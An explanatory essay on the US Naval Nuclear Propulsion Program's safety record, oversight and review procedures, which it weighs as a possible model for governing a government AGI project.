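# The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's Safety Culture and What a State AGI Effort Could Copy from It

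## What is the program, and why compare it with a state AGI effort?

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program is a joint organization of the US Navy and the Department of Energy. It is responsible for every reactor in the American fleet, from design to disposal, and is run by Naval Reactors, a headquarters office in Washington. The program dates from August 1948, when the Navy put Captain Hyman Rickover in charge of a small nuclear power branch. Rickover, an engineer who had learned reactor technology at the government's atomic laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, led the program for more than 33 years. USS Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, got under way in January 1955. The program reports no reactor accident in its history, which is the main reason outsiders study it.

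Some of those outsiders have AI in mind. A commission that advises Congress has recommended a government program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Other writers expect such a program regardless of that advice. It would give the state control of a dangerous and partly secret technology across successive presidencies. Naval Reactors has worked under those conditions since the Truman administration.

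### How a reactor drives a ship

A naval reactor makes steam without air. Uranium atoms split in the core and give off heat. Pumps push water through the core in a closed, welded loop, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. In a steam generator, heat from this water passes through a watertight wall and boils the water in a second loop. The steam spins one set of turbines to turn the propellers and another to make the ship's electricity, then condenses and returns to the steam generator. The water in the two loops never mixes (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025), so radioactive material in the first stays out of the second.

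Earlier submarines ran on diesel engines, which need air. They could stay submerged on batteries for some hours, but then had to come up to or near the surface to recharge, where an enemy could find them. A nuclear submarine can stay submerged until its food runs low, which made it hard to destroy in a surprise attack. By 1960, American nuclear submarines were on patrol with Polaris missiles, ready to retaliate if the Soviet Union struck first (Williams 2026, *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*).

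The Navy tried two kinds of reactor at the start. Nautilus had a pressurized-water reactor, and USS Seawolf, which went to sea in 1957, had one cooled by liquid metal. Seawolf's reactor ran successfully until its first refueling, but experience led the Navy to prefer water, and every later American nuclear warship has used it.

Safety mattered from the beginning, partly because the crew eats and sleeps close to the reactor, depends on it for air, water, heat and propulsion, and cannot evacuate a submerged submarine. The designers therefore put heavy shielding around the reactor and chose fuel that retains its radioactive products even under battle shock. Since no scientists sail with the ship, they also designed the plant to remain stable through changes in power without immediate action by the operators. By the program's own account, a typical crew member receives less radiation than a colleague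 in an office ashore.

The other early pressure was the need for port access. A warship that ports refuse to admit loses much of its use, and the program understood that acceptance at home and abroad would depend on a clean environmental record. Its ships now have access to more than 150 ports in over 50 foreign countries and dependencies.

The civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which then controlled nuclear development, built its reactor testing station on a remote site in Idaho so that distance and engineering safeguards together would limit the harm from an accident. A history from the Idaho National Laboratory contrasts this with Rickover's approach. Rickover could not rely on distance, because a submarine takes its reactor into port with the crew on board. His own test, which Williams quotes, was whether he would be happy to have his son operate the reactor.

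### The parts and their size

Naval Reactors has a small headquarters, whose engineers write the standards and specifications for all work in the program and make the major technical decisions on design, purchasing, operation, maintenance and training. This power to set technical requirements and to approve or refuse any departure from them is usually called *technical authority*. Resident representatives watch the work at the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors. The director, at present Admiral William Houston, holds a Navy post and also serves as a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of the Energy Department that contains Naval Reactors.

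The table gives the remaining details. The headquarters staff count and ship numbers come from the Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, and most of the other figures come from the program's booklet.

| Part | What it does | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters and field offices | Set requirements, decide technical questions, oversee contractors | 246 federal posts on the Energy budget |
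| Bettis and Knolls laboratories | Design reactors and support the ships in service | Nearly 8,000 staff |
| Naval Reactors Facility, Idaho | Receives and examines spent fuel | One site |
| Schools and training reactors | Teach theory, then operation on a working reactor | Schools and moored training ships in South Carolina, a land-based reactor in New York |
| Shipyards | Build, refuel, repair and retire ships | Two private and four public yards, about 70,000 employees |
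| Suppliers | Make the reactor components | Many private firms, with 4 to 8 years of work on the heaviest parts |
| Fleet crews | Operate the plants | 66 submarines and 11 aircraft carriers |

The program has 96 reactor plants by the latest count, down from 103 in 2003. The 96 include those on the ships in the table and on three platforms for research, development and training. Headquarters had about 380 people in 2003. The current figure of 246 posts is not evidence that headquarters has shrunk, because it excludes everyone the Navy pays and includes the field office that oversees the laboratories. By either count, a few hundred officials direct the nuclear work of an industry with tens of thousands of employees.

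That industry includes only two U.S. shipyards that can build nuclear-powered ships, General Dynamics Electric Boat in Connecticut and Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Next-Generation Attack Submarine (SSN[X]) Program*. If one does poor work, the Navy has only one alternative.

The program also remains responsible for its ships, reactors and buildings after they are retired. By the end of 2024 it had recycled 135 nuclear warships and sent 144 defueled reactor compartments to the Energy Department's Hanford site. Houston (2026), in *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, told a Senate subcommittee that the program has about $7 billion in environmental liabilities, a significant part of it for disused buildings and infrastructure.

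None of this guarantees that a tired operator will report an odd reading. That depends on *safety culture*, the shared habits and expectations that determine how an organization treats hazards when nobody is checking. Rickover gave more attention to it than to regulation. When he testified to Congress after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania, he spent most of his time on the operators' lack of training and weak sense of responsibility, according to Yang's *Rickover’s Lessons*, a study of Rickover as a guide for industrial policy.

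### What a state AGI effort would be

A state AGI effort is a project owned or directed by a national government to build AGI. The definition includes projects that a government directs but doesn't own because the best-known proposals would leave much of the work with private companies.

The most official of them is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (November 2024), which urged Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission defines AGI as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, a more demanding definition than the ordinary one and one that many people would call superintelligence. It was much less definite about how to organize the program. One of its members, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts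 with AI companies, and that the Commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch.

In *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former AI lab employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He does not think it has to mean outright nationalization. The companies might work with the Pentagon the way Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, or the leading labs and cloud providers might form a joint venture with the government, while a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

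Aschenbrenner expects the state to step in for several reasons. He argues that private firms cannot keep determined foreign spies from stealing their models, that the head of a company should not have sole command of something as powerful as a weapon of mass destruction, and that competing firms will be tempted to skimp on safety just when the decisions are hardest. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also makes the security point, citing a RAND report which found that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a motivated state from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are in effect the model itself).

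The argument about command is the most relevant to Naval Reactors. Aschenbrenner trusts the state over a company because its courts, laws and military norms have long checked the use of force. That may be so, but this argument is about who gives the orders, and it leaves open whether a government laboratory would notice a technical fault and stop work in time. Aschenbrenner concedes that he is not confident a government project would handle such choices well. Naval Reactors offers evidence on whether one can, at least for one technology.

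In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) respond to the Commission by proposing a large public program modeled instead on Apollo, which was civilian and open. They argue that a secret, military and highly centralized project would feed public distrust, and that AGI will be useful in too many fields to treat as a single weapon. If they are right, Naval Reactors is a less natural model, because it serves a military customer and its technology has essentially one use.

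### How far governments have gone

As of December 2026, no government appears to have publicly started a project like the one the Commission recommended. The closest American effort is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. The department's own *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the goal as the world's most powerful scientific platform.

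Much of the Mission's first year went into grants. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first-year cohort. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) puts the October 2026 round of larger, second-phase awards at $159 million. That round is only part of the Mission's budget, but as a rough comparison, Naval Reactors received $2.1 billion through the Energy Department for fiscal year 2026.

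A spread of research awards is a long way from a government laboratory that trains an AGI, though the Energy Department now uses the more ambitious phrase "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". Genesis and Naval Reactors also happen to be in the same department, Genesis under Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, and Naval Reactors under the under secretary for nuclear security. If Genesis ever grew into a state AGI effort, the officials in charge would therefore have Naval Reactors within their own department.

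### The worry about the next administration

If a state AGI effort adopted careful rules about when to halt a training run and who may release a model, the next administration could drop them. This has already happened to rules for private developers. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. He didn't need a vote in Congress, because a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order alone.

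The parallel is loose because Order 14110 instructed federal agencies and put duties on companies, and no new president has yet inherited a government AGI laboratory. An administration that owned the laboratory might take more care over its safety rules because it would be blamed for an accident. It might also find the rules easier to waive, with no outside company to object.

*Insulation* is a program's legal or practical protection from changes in political leadership, and Naval Reactors has an unusual amount of it. The program's structure is set out in Executive Order 12344, issued in 1982, which Congress has written into law, so a president cannot revoke it alone. But elections exist partly to change what the government does, and insulation can preserve bad rules as easily as good ones.

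Two naval officers, Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez, proposed copying Naval Reactors for AI while the Pentagon was still forming its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Their War on the Rocks article, *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, was about AI in combat systems. They wanted a single officer, answerable to the head of the Navy, to have authority over the program's structure, training and personnel. They also wanted that officer to draw on a second source of authority outside the Navy, as Rickover had drawn on the Atomic Energy Commission, and thought the new center might provide it.

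Some of what McLemore and Jimenez say about safety carries over to more general AI. They would train sailors in the theory behind the systems and teach them to distrust an algorithm's output. They also point out that switching an AI system off in the middle of a fight may not be the safest choice. A submarine crew has a similar problem with its reactor, which it depends on for propulsion and air. But McLemore and Jimenez's main complaint is that the Navy was slow to adopt AI and that no one person answered for the result. They do not discuss what would happen to such an office under the next president.

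## How good is the safety record, and who can check it?

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program claims in its booklet that there has "never been a reactor accident" in its history, nor any release of radioactivity that harmed human health or the environment. The claim is probably true in the sense the program intends, but it is narrower than it sounds, and for some of it the public has little evidence besides the program's word.

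### What counts as an accident

Officials have worded the claim in several ways. In *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* (2003), the program's then director told the House Science Committee that nuclear ships had steamed 128 million miles without a reactor accident and with "no measurable negative impact" on the environment or human health. More recently, Williams wrote that American vessels had never had a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity "that has harmed human health or the environment". Taken literally, Williams's wording covers only vessels and leaves room for an accident that did no such harm, though this is probably just loose drafting. Neither statement defines "reactor accident", so readers have to work out what would break the record.

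The program's yearly *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) gives the best clue about its safety record. The report explains that a sunken reactor could release its radioactive fuel products only if the fuel melted and the welded system around it also ruptured. Most engineers would take "reactor accident" to mean damaged fuel.

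The Energy Department appoints an Accident Investigation Board when an event gives someone an external radiation dose of 10 rem or more, which is twice what federal rules allow a nuclear worker in a year. The naval program has never had such an event, according to Mueller, Caskey and Bradford (2026), in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities*.

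By either test, a small coolant leak, a falsified log or the loss of a ship does not count. USS Thresher and USS Scorpion sank in the 1960s, and their reactors are still on the Atlantic floor. Samples taken as late as 1998 showed no sign that the fuel had leaked, though the sediment near both wrecks contained low levels of radioactive cobalt-60 from their cooling systems.

### The latest figures

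Nuclear operating experience is usually measured in reactor-years, each being one reactor in service for one year. The program's newest total, more than 7,700, comes from a program description at the end of a local newspaper profile, The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*. It is consistent with the booklet's figure of over 7,600 at the end of 2024. The ships have steamed more than 179 million miles, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026).

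These reactor-years seem to measure calendar time rather than operating time. NASA (2003), a study of the program's safety methods, put the total at 5,400 in July 2003. The program therefore added about 2,200 over about the next 21 years. That is a little over 100 a year, close to the number of reactors it had. A submarine tied up at a pier apparently counts as much as one at sea, so the total overstates how long the reactors have run.

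The figures for radiation dose are more detailed. Mueller and colleagues report that in 2025 shipyard workers received a combined 236 rem and fleet personnel 104 rem, an average of 0.009 rem per monitored shipyard worker and 0.006 rem per person in the fleet. Both totals rose from 2024, in the shipyards because more ships were in overhaul, but together they are about 2 percent of the 1966 peak. Nobody in the program has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. The average nuclear-trained sailor living on a ship received less than 3 percent of the dose an average American gets from natural background radiation.

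The program adopted its limit of 5 rem a year in 1967, well before federal rules made the same limit binding in 1994. But the program's claim that nobody has exceeded the limit covers only the years since 1969, which suggests that somebody exceeded it in the first two years.

Doses this low make health effects very hard to detect. By the standard estimates, one extra rem over a career raises a worker's chance of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.04 percent, and the average career dose in the program is below 1 rem. The booklet cites university studies of submariners and shipyard workers, the largest covering more than 370,000 people, and states that none showed a cancer risk linked to radiation. Mueller and colleagues are more careful, mentioning one study of a limited population that found a slight rise in leukemia with dose and acknowledging that studies at such low doses cannot settle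 whether an effect exists.

The main environmental figure is the long-lived gamma radioactivity that ships and bases release within 12 miles of shore. The total for all ports has stayed below 0.002 curie a year since 1971. Mueller and colleagues compare this to the natural radioactivity in the top inch of soil on a half-acre lot. The Navy found no cobalt-60 in the approximately 1,300 harbor sediment samples it took in 2025, though it had found low levels near a few piers in earlier years.

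The 0.002 curie figure excludes tritium and carbon-14, which don't emit gamma rays. The program releases less than 200 curies of tritium and less than 100 curies of carbon-14 a year, nearly all of the tritium far out at sea. Both are much less hazardous per curie than cobalt-60, and both occur naturally in far larger amounts, so leaving them out is defensible. But someone who sees only the 0.002 curie figure would not know about these releases.

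### What zero accidents can prove

A long run without accidents limits how high the accident rate can plausibly be. Suppose accidents occur independently, at a constant rate of *r* per reactor-year. The chance of seeing none in *N* reactor-years is then e^(−*rN*), which is about 5 percent when *r* is 3/*N*. At any higher rate, the program would have had a more than 95 percent chance of at least one accident, so statisticians call 3/*N* the 95 percent upper bound on the rate.

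The table applies this to three parts of the record. The last column shows what the upper bound would mean for a program with 96 reactors, the number it has now.

| Stretch of the record | Accident-free reactor-years | Upper bound per reactor-year | Average gap between accidents at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to 2003 | 5,400 | 1 in 1,800 | 19 years |
| Start to the latest total | 7,700 | About 1 in 2,570 | 27 years |
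| 2003 to the latest total | 2,300 | About 1 in 770 | 8 years |

So the whole record by itself can't rule out a rate as high as one accident somewhere in the program every 27 years. That figure is an upper bound, and engineers have other reasons to think the true rate is lower.

The count is strong evidence against an accident rate as high as 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, since the chance of a clean record this long at that rate would be less than 1 in 2,000. It is much less useful for telling a good program from a superb one. The chance of a clean record is 46 percent at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 99 percent at 1 in a million, so a rate a hundred times safer makes the observed record only about twice as likely. To bring the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000, the program would need 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, which at its present size would take more than 230 years from now.

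The assumptions are also generous. NASA counted 27 different plant designs by 2003, so the total combines early experimental plants with modern ones. Ships of one class share a design, so a flaw could affect many reactors at once, which breaks the assumption that accidents are independent. The Columbia-class submarine, now under construction, has a new reactor that has not yet operated at sea.

The accident rate can also change over time. Rickover ran the program for nearly half its history, and a clean record in 1970 is weak evidence about the habits of engineers today. Counting only the years since 2003 leaves 2,300 reactor-years, which makes the upper bound on the accident rate more than three times as high.

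In many industries, analysts get around this by counting smaller failures, which happen often enough to show a trend. That is difficult here because, as performance improved, the program widened its definition of a radiological "incident" to include smaller and smaller errors. Mueller and colleagues therefore warn that the counts cannot be compared over time. The wider definition may well be good for safety, since it keeps people's attention on minor mistakes, but it leaves outsiders without a simple series that shows whether the program is getting better or worse.

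### Known lapses

Several failures have become public. In October 2007 the Navy disclosed that sailors on the submarine USS Hampton had skipped required checks of the reactor's water chemistry for weeks and falsified the records. Badly controlled water chemistry corrodes the plant over time, but the Navy reported no damage to the reactor. It removed the captain from command and disciplined several crew members.

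The next year the Navy found that another submarine, USS Houston, had been leaking slightly radioactive water through a valve for about two years. During that time the submarine visited ports in Japan, Guam and Hawaii. The amount of radioactivity was tiny and the Navy reported no harm to anyone, but it had to explain to the Japanese government why nobody had noticed the leak.

The exam cheating at the Charleston training unit in South Carolina was arguably worse. In early 2014 the Navy announced that senior sailors who taught new reactor operators there had been sharing answers to a qualification exam. Investigators concluded that the cheating went back about seven years, and the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors from the nuclear program. The Navy found out because a sailor reported the cheating.

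None of this contradicts the no-accident claim. The Houston leak is also compatible with the claim about releases, since that claim concerns harm. But in the Hampton and Charleston cases, people falsified the evidence the program uses to judge whether its plants and operators are sound. Charleston is more troubling because the program's own audits missed it for so long. However, the Navy announced both cases itself and punished the people responsible, which officials intent on protecting the program's image might have avoided.

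The roughly $7 billion in environmental liabilities that Houston reported is hard to reconcile with the claim of no adverse effect on the environment, although any nuclear program of this age would have a large cleanup bill, and this one is not evidence of a hidden accident. *Nuclear Health and Safety*, a 1991 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), also fits poorly with that claim. It noted that minor environmental and safety accidents had occurred at the program's laboratories and training reactors, and that past activities had left environmental problems that needed continuous monitoring.

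Some of the cleanup has gone well. In 2006 the program finished clearing a training reactor site in Windsor, Connecticut, for any future use, and state and federal environmental agencies checked the work. In 2026 the Energy Department finished removing the Idaho reactor that was the prototype for Nautilus. When the Charleston and Mare Island shipyards closed in 1996, the program had to remove only 2 to 3 microcuries of its radioactivity from each, about as much as a household smoke detector contains.

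### Who looks in from outside

A commercial power company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it can run a reactor, and the NRC can shut the plant down. The Navy needs no such license, because the Atomic Energy Act exempts military reactors. The NRC reviews new naval reactor designs when the program submits them, and its engineers can raise objections, but the program's director decides what to do with their advice.

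The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board does not oversee Naval Reactors. Congress set it up in 1988 as an independent watchdog for the Energy Department's defense nuclear sites, mainly those that make and maintain weapons. But the law that defines its jurisdiction excludes every facility and activity covered by Executive Order 12344, which includes all of Naval Reactors.

What remains is a patchwork:

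| Outside body | What it can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | New reactor designs | Advises only and cannot refuse a license |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Other defense nuclear sites | No remit over Naval Reactors |
| GAO | Records and sites, usually at Congress's request | Can recommend changes but not order them |
| Congressional committees | Budget, law and the director's testimony | Depend heavily on what the program tells them |
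| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Harbors and closed shipyards | Latest harbor reports date from 2005 |
| State agencies | Water, sediment and radiation near bases | Test the surroundings, not the reactor |

GAO (1991) is the deepest of these inspections on the public record. Mike Synar, who chaired a House subcommittee on energy and the environment, requested it after allegations about overexposed employees, reactor safety, asbestos and badly managed radioactive waste. The review lasted 14 months, and the auditors reportedly read more than 1,700 of some 12,000 event reports.

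GAO's April testimony, *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991), was favorable to the program. GAO reported that the laboratories and sites fully complied with federal and state standards on radioactive releases, and that it had found no sign of anyone exceeding the annual dose limit. It judged the safety measures consistent with the requirements for commercial reactors. It also noted a ten-year, $68 million effort to remove or stabilize asbestos. After years of testifying about trouble in the Energy Department, GAO told the committee it was a pleasure to discuss "a positive program".

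This is good evidence, but it is 35 years old and covers the program's Energy Department facilities rather than the ships. The program's own people wrote all the event reports, and the auditors read a minority of them. A sample of that size would very likely reveal a common problem but could easily miss a rare one, and it would not show an event that nobody wrote down.

Other agencies have checked particular sites. In 1983 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health examined radiation control at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine and concluded that unreported accidents or undocumented exposures were very unlikely there. The EPA has surveyed many of the harbors where nuclear ships are based and agreed with the Navy's results. States still do some monitoring. Washington State's health department, for example, published a joint sampling report with the Puget Sound shipyard covering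 the year to July 2025. An Energy Department laboratory also rechecks samples from each harbor every year, but that department is one of the two that run the program.

Complaints from insiders have sometimes led to outside audits. GAO (1980) investigated 17 allegations by two former instructors at the Windsor training site, including claims of valves leaking radioactive water and steam, asbestos dust, and frequent malfunctions. This kind of scrutiny depends on someone being willing to report problems and Congress taking the reports seriously.

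### A program that regulates itself

Critics object that the same office designs the reactors, writes the safety rules, enforces them, decides what is secret and publishes the results. This description is largely accurate, and most of the arrangement was deliberately established by law. Bowman told Congress that Order 12344 and the later statutes make the director responsible for "prescribing and enforcing standards and regulations" on radiation for workers and the public. Program staff write the annual reports on doses and the environment, and the director approves them. Much of the reactor design is classified, so an independent engineer cannot recalculate the safety margins from public documents.

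The handling of injury claims shows how this can affect a published record. The dose report's table of compensation claims for radiation injury lists 1,902 claims and 73 awards, all of which the Navy considers unjustified. Since 2023 the program has left out new claims filed with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), saying that the VA grants them without a medical or scientific basis. In 2025 alone, veterans filed 1,640 of these claims and the VA granted 128, more awards than the table lists for the program's whole history.

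The Navy may be right about the science. In 89 percent of the 2025 claims the lifetime dose was under 1 rem, and the VA considers factors other than dose. Mueller and colleagues disclose the omission, with the numbers, in a footnote to the table. They also disclose that in 2020 the program found its VA data incomplete and added 43 missing awards. The omission is therefore not concealment. But the Navy both disputes the awards and chooses which ones to count. An independent regulator would probably have kept them in and let the Navy argue its case beside them.

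The program can also relax its own rules without an outside regulator's approval. Until 2022 it had a second dose limit, of 3 rem in any quarter, which it dropped because stricter local controls had made it less necessary. The change made no practical difference, since nobody has exceeded 2 rem in a full year since 1979, but a future change might.

Bowman defended the arrangement by arguing that the people who make the decisions must understand the technology, and that safety works better as everyone's job than as the job of a separate department that polices the rest. He did keep a small group of reactor safety analysts at headquarters, whose work included checking that the staff had not come to treat threats to safety as normal. They were independent of the engineers they checked, but they reported to the director like everyone else.

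The program also cites outsiders who have agreed with it, and Houston credits "transparent regulatory oversight" for some of the trust in it. NASA's favorable study is weaker support than it might seem. NASA undertook it to learn from Naval Reactors, with the program's full cooperation, and the program's own head of reactor safety signed the report to verify its account of how the program works. The study carefully describes the program's methods but was never meant to audit its results.

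A better argument is that a serious accident would be very hard to hide. Thousands of sailors and shipyard workers would know about a melted core, and a large release would show up in water that state agencies can test. The United States also tells governments that admit its ships that its naval reactors have had no accidents, for instance in the *Fact Sheet on U.S. Nuclear Powered Warship (NPW) Safety* on the Japanese foreign ministry's website. If that claim proved false, the Navy could lose access to their ports. It therefore seems reasonable, even for someone who doesn't trust the program very much, to believe that no U.S. naval reactor has had a major accident.

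The same reasoning does not apply to near misses. If a reactor came close to damaging its fuel and then recovered, a state inspector would find no trace of it in the harbor. The evidence would be in event reports that the program does not routinely publish.

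## How does the safety regime work from day to day?

Those event reports are part of a larger routine of letters, reviews and examinations, which NASA described almost step by step in 2003. *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy*, an authorized history (Duncan, 1990), describes the same office as it worked around 1980. The two accounts agree on so much that most of the routine evidently outlasted Rickover, who retired in 1982. The program cooperated with both works, so neither is good evidence of how often people follow the routine in practice. Both are also old, and Naval Reactors may since have changed many of the details.

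### One change, from laboratory to ship

Suppose that in 2003 an engineer at Bettis, one of the program's two design laboratories, wanted to change the material in a valve. The laboratory would write a formal recommendation, and its experts in every related field would review it. The laboratory could not ask headquarters for its view first, because the program wanted the laboratory's independent judgment. If anyone at Bettis disagreed, the recommendation had to include the objection and the laboratory's reasons for not following it. The author would send copies to headquarters and to Knolls, the other laboratory.

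At headquarters the letter went to the engineer responsible for that kind of valve, who was three levels below the director. This engineer asked other sections for comments, often went back to the laboratory with questions, and then decided whether to approve the change. The engineer then wrote the reply and circulated it for *concurrence*, the written agreement that every affected technical section must give before headquarters issues a decision. For a valve, that might mean the sections for components, fluid systems and materials, plus the project officer for the ship.

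The author chose who had to concur and who would only get a copy. Anyone who got a copy could ask to join the concurrence list or to have someone else added, which gave some protection against an author who forgot an expert or hoped to avoid one. Each reviewer had to be satisfied that the change was sound in their own discipline and made sense as a whole, so a metallurgist could not approve a valve's alloy and ignore an obvious problem with the valve.

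Meanwhile, a pink copy of the reply went to the director, who could put any letter on hold. The author and their section head usually had to clear a held letter with the director before it could go out. Bowman dated this practice to July 1949. In Rickover's time, according to Duncan, section heads could not intercept or alter a "pink", so Rickover saw what the junior engineer had proposed.

If two engineers could not agree, their section heads tried to settle the matter. If that failed, whoever still objected wrote a dissent. The director then heard both sides and either decided or asked for more evidence. Military staff at headquarters wore civilian clothes so that an ensign who knew the subject could argue more easily with a captain who didn't. Bowman told Congress that dissenters had no reason to fear reprisal and that he gave a minority view the same weight as the consensus.

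It is hard to tell how much difference the right to dissent made, because neither Bowman nor NASA gives the number of written dissents or the share that succeeded. Dissent must have taken some courage under Rickover. The foreword to Duncan's book, by a submarine officer who had known Rickover since the 1940s, lists invective and fear among Rickover's tools. But Duncan describes stormy meetings between Rickover and his engineers, with arguments loud enough to be heard some distance down the corridor.

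Checks could continue after reviewers had agreed to a reply. If the reply had changed substantially during review, the author had to go back to everyone who had already concurred. If the reply changed how sailors ran the plant, fleet officers on shore duty reviewed it, and headquarters sometimes had a crew try the new procedure under controlled conditions. After the reply went out, the laboratories and shipyards that received it were supposed to object if they thought headquarters had made a technical mistake.

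All this took place on paper. Nobody could act on an email, and an agreement by telephone counted only after someone had written it down. Urgent problems went through the same reviews, but faster. In 2003, for example, headquarters spent about 36 hours evaluating a problem with one circuit, restricted how crews could operate the plant, and then developed a permanent repair.

The procedure places a heavy load on the director. Duncan writes that a secretary brought Rickover a new stack of mail every few hours, that a messenger met him at the dock after sea trials with a briefcase of documents, and that he sometimes worked on his mail hours after surgery. Under a director who read less carefully, the procedure could remain formally in place but would lose much of its value.

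### One person to answer for it

Having so many signatures on a letter might seem to leave nobody responsible for it. Rickover had thought about this problem for decades, and he addressed it before a House subcommittee on May 24, 1979, eight weeks after the Three Mile Island accident. In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), he argued that when officials share responsibility, none of them has it. He recalled Thomas Nast's cartoon of the Tweed Ring, a group of corrupt New York politicians, in which the men stand in a circle and each points at the next.

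Rickover thought government work often went wrong because different officials ran research, construction, training and repairs, and each could blame the others. He therefore insisted on a single position responsible for all of it, in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission.

Concurrence meant that more people had to agree to a letter, but it did not relieve the author of responsibility. As NASA describes it, the engineer who wrote the letter and that engineer's section head remained responsible for the safety of the action, however many others had signed. The reviewers and the director were responsible too. Rickover's maxim, which Bowman quoted to Congress, was that a person could share or delegate responsibility without having any less of it.

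He developed the doctrine in a magazine article that September, which Yang reprints with an introduction in *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors*. Rickover wrote that people should treat a job as if they owned it and would keep it indefinitely, because someone looking for the next post will neglect the long term. But he did not think ownership was enough. Even dedicated people make mistakes, so their work needs an independent check. They also grow attached to their projects, and the person in charge must be ready to cancel a favorite one when the facts require it. In his testimony, he said he had stopped work several times to redesign or rebuild equipment, despite the cost and delay.

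A system that can trace every failure to a person may also give people a reason to hide failures. The sailors on USS Hampton who skipped their chemistry checks falsified the log, perhaps because they knew the Navy would hold them responsible. The program tries to limit this danger by investigating what happened separately from who was to blame.

Rickover warned the subcommittee against copying any one of his practices on its own. An admiral whose conventionally powered ships kept having engineering trouble had once asked him for a procedure that the nuclear program used to find faulty equipment. Rickover supplied it, but it did not solve the problem. He believed the program's parts worked only together. This is plausible, but it is also convenient for him as the program's founder, because it means that a failed copy can never be evidence against the program itself.

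### Why the safety section has no veto

Naval Reactors practices *mainstreamed safety*, which makes every engineer responsible for safety. Many other organizations that handle dangerous technology instead have a safety department that can stop the engineers. At Naval Reactors headquarters in 2003, about 25 section heads reported to the director, and one of them ran Reactor Safety and Analysis. That section analyzed unlikely worst-case accidents, kept up with civilian reactor rules and remembered how the program had handled past problems. Like any other section, it could concur in a letter or dissent from it, but it had no special veto.

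Bowman explained the reasoning with a story from his time as the Navy's personnel chief. He had told a gathering at the military's equal-opportunity institute that he planned to put them out of work in a few years. He meant that a good organization should not need specialists to remind managers to do the right thing.

There are also practical arguments against leaving safety to a separate department. Engineers who expect it to catch mistakes may look less hard for them, so the program's laboratories told their staff that outside reviews did not reduce their own responsibility. A separate department may also join a design late, when changes are expensive, whereas the safety section at Naval Reactors took part while engineers were still making design decisions. Reviewers who are more independent of a program also tend to know less about it. NASA called this the "independence dilemma" and considered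 a reviewer with both independence and current technical knowledge desirable but hard to find.

The main argument against this arrangement is that the director, who has the final say in safety disputes, also has to deliver working ships. Unlike the director, the head of the safety section had no ship or component to deliver and was fairly free of cost pressure. NASA rated reviewers' independence from 0 to 5 and gave this section head a 2, because the post reported to the top of the same program. It gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reviews of new naval reactors a 4 and Congress's auditors a 5.

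The Navy used a different model for the rest of the submarine. A manager building a new submarine had to reach agreement with an engineer from a separate technical office, and they could take disputes to an assistant secretary of the Navy, who was outside both offices. NASA's team admired Naval Reactors but recommended stronger independent safety and engineering bodies for NASA. It also cautioned that each additional veto would reduce the project manager's authority, and with it the manager's accountability.

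A veto for the safety section would probably add little under a technically able director who is willing to delay a ship, but it might matter a great deal under a weak or hurried one, since nobody else inside the program can overrule the director. Mainstreaming therefore depends heavily on choosing the right director.

The program had other checks below the director. Each laboratory had safety committees that were independent of the engineers doing the work, but they could only comment, and the laboratory's general manager settled any disagreement. The program gave vetoes to people close to the work. When a shipyard tested a new reactor plant, representatives of the shipyard, the crew, the laboratory and the local Naval Reactors office had to approve the test documents unanimously, and any of them could stop an operation that looked unsafe.

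### Small problems and what happens to them

Naval Reactors sorts problems into a triangle, with many small ones at the base and a reactor accident at the tip. The idea is that people who deal with the small ones will have fewer serious ones. NASA describes three orders of problem:

| Order | Kind of problem | Who dealt with it in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Incident | The captain or head of the site reported directly to the director, and headquarters took part in every case |
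| 2nd | Near miss | Local managers usually held a formal review, and headquarters joined in some cases |
| 3rd | Deficiency | The ship or site corrected it, though the director could choose to get involved |

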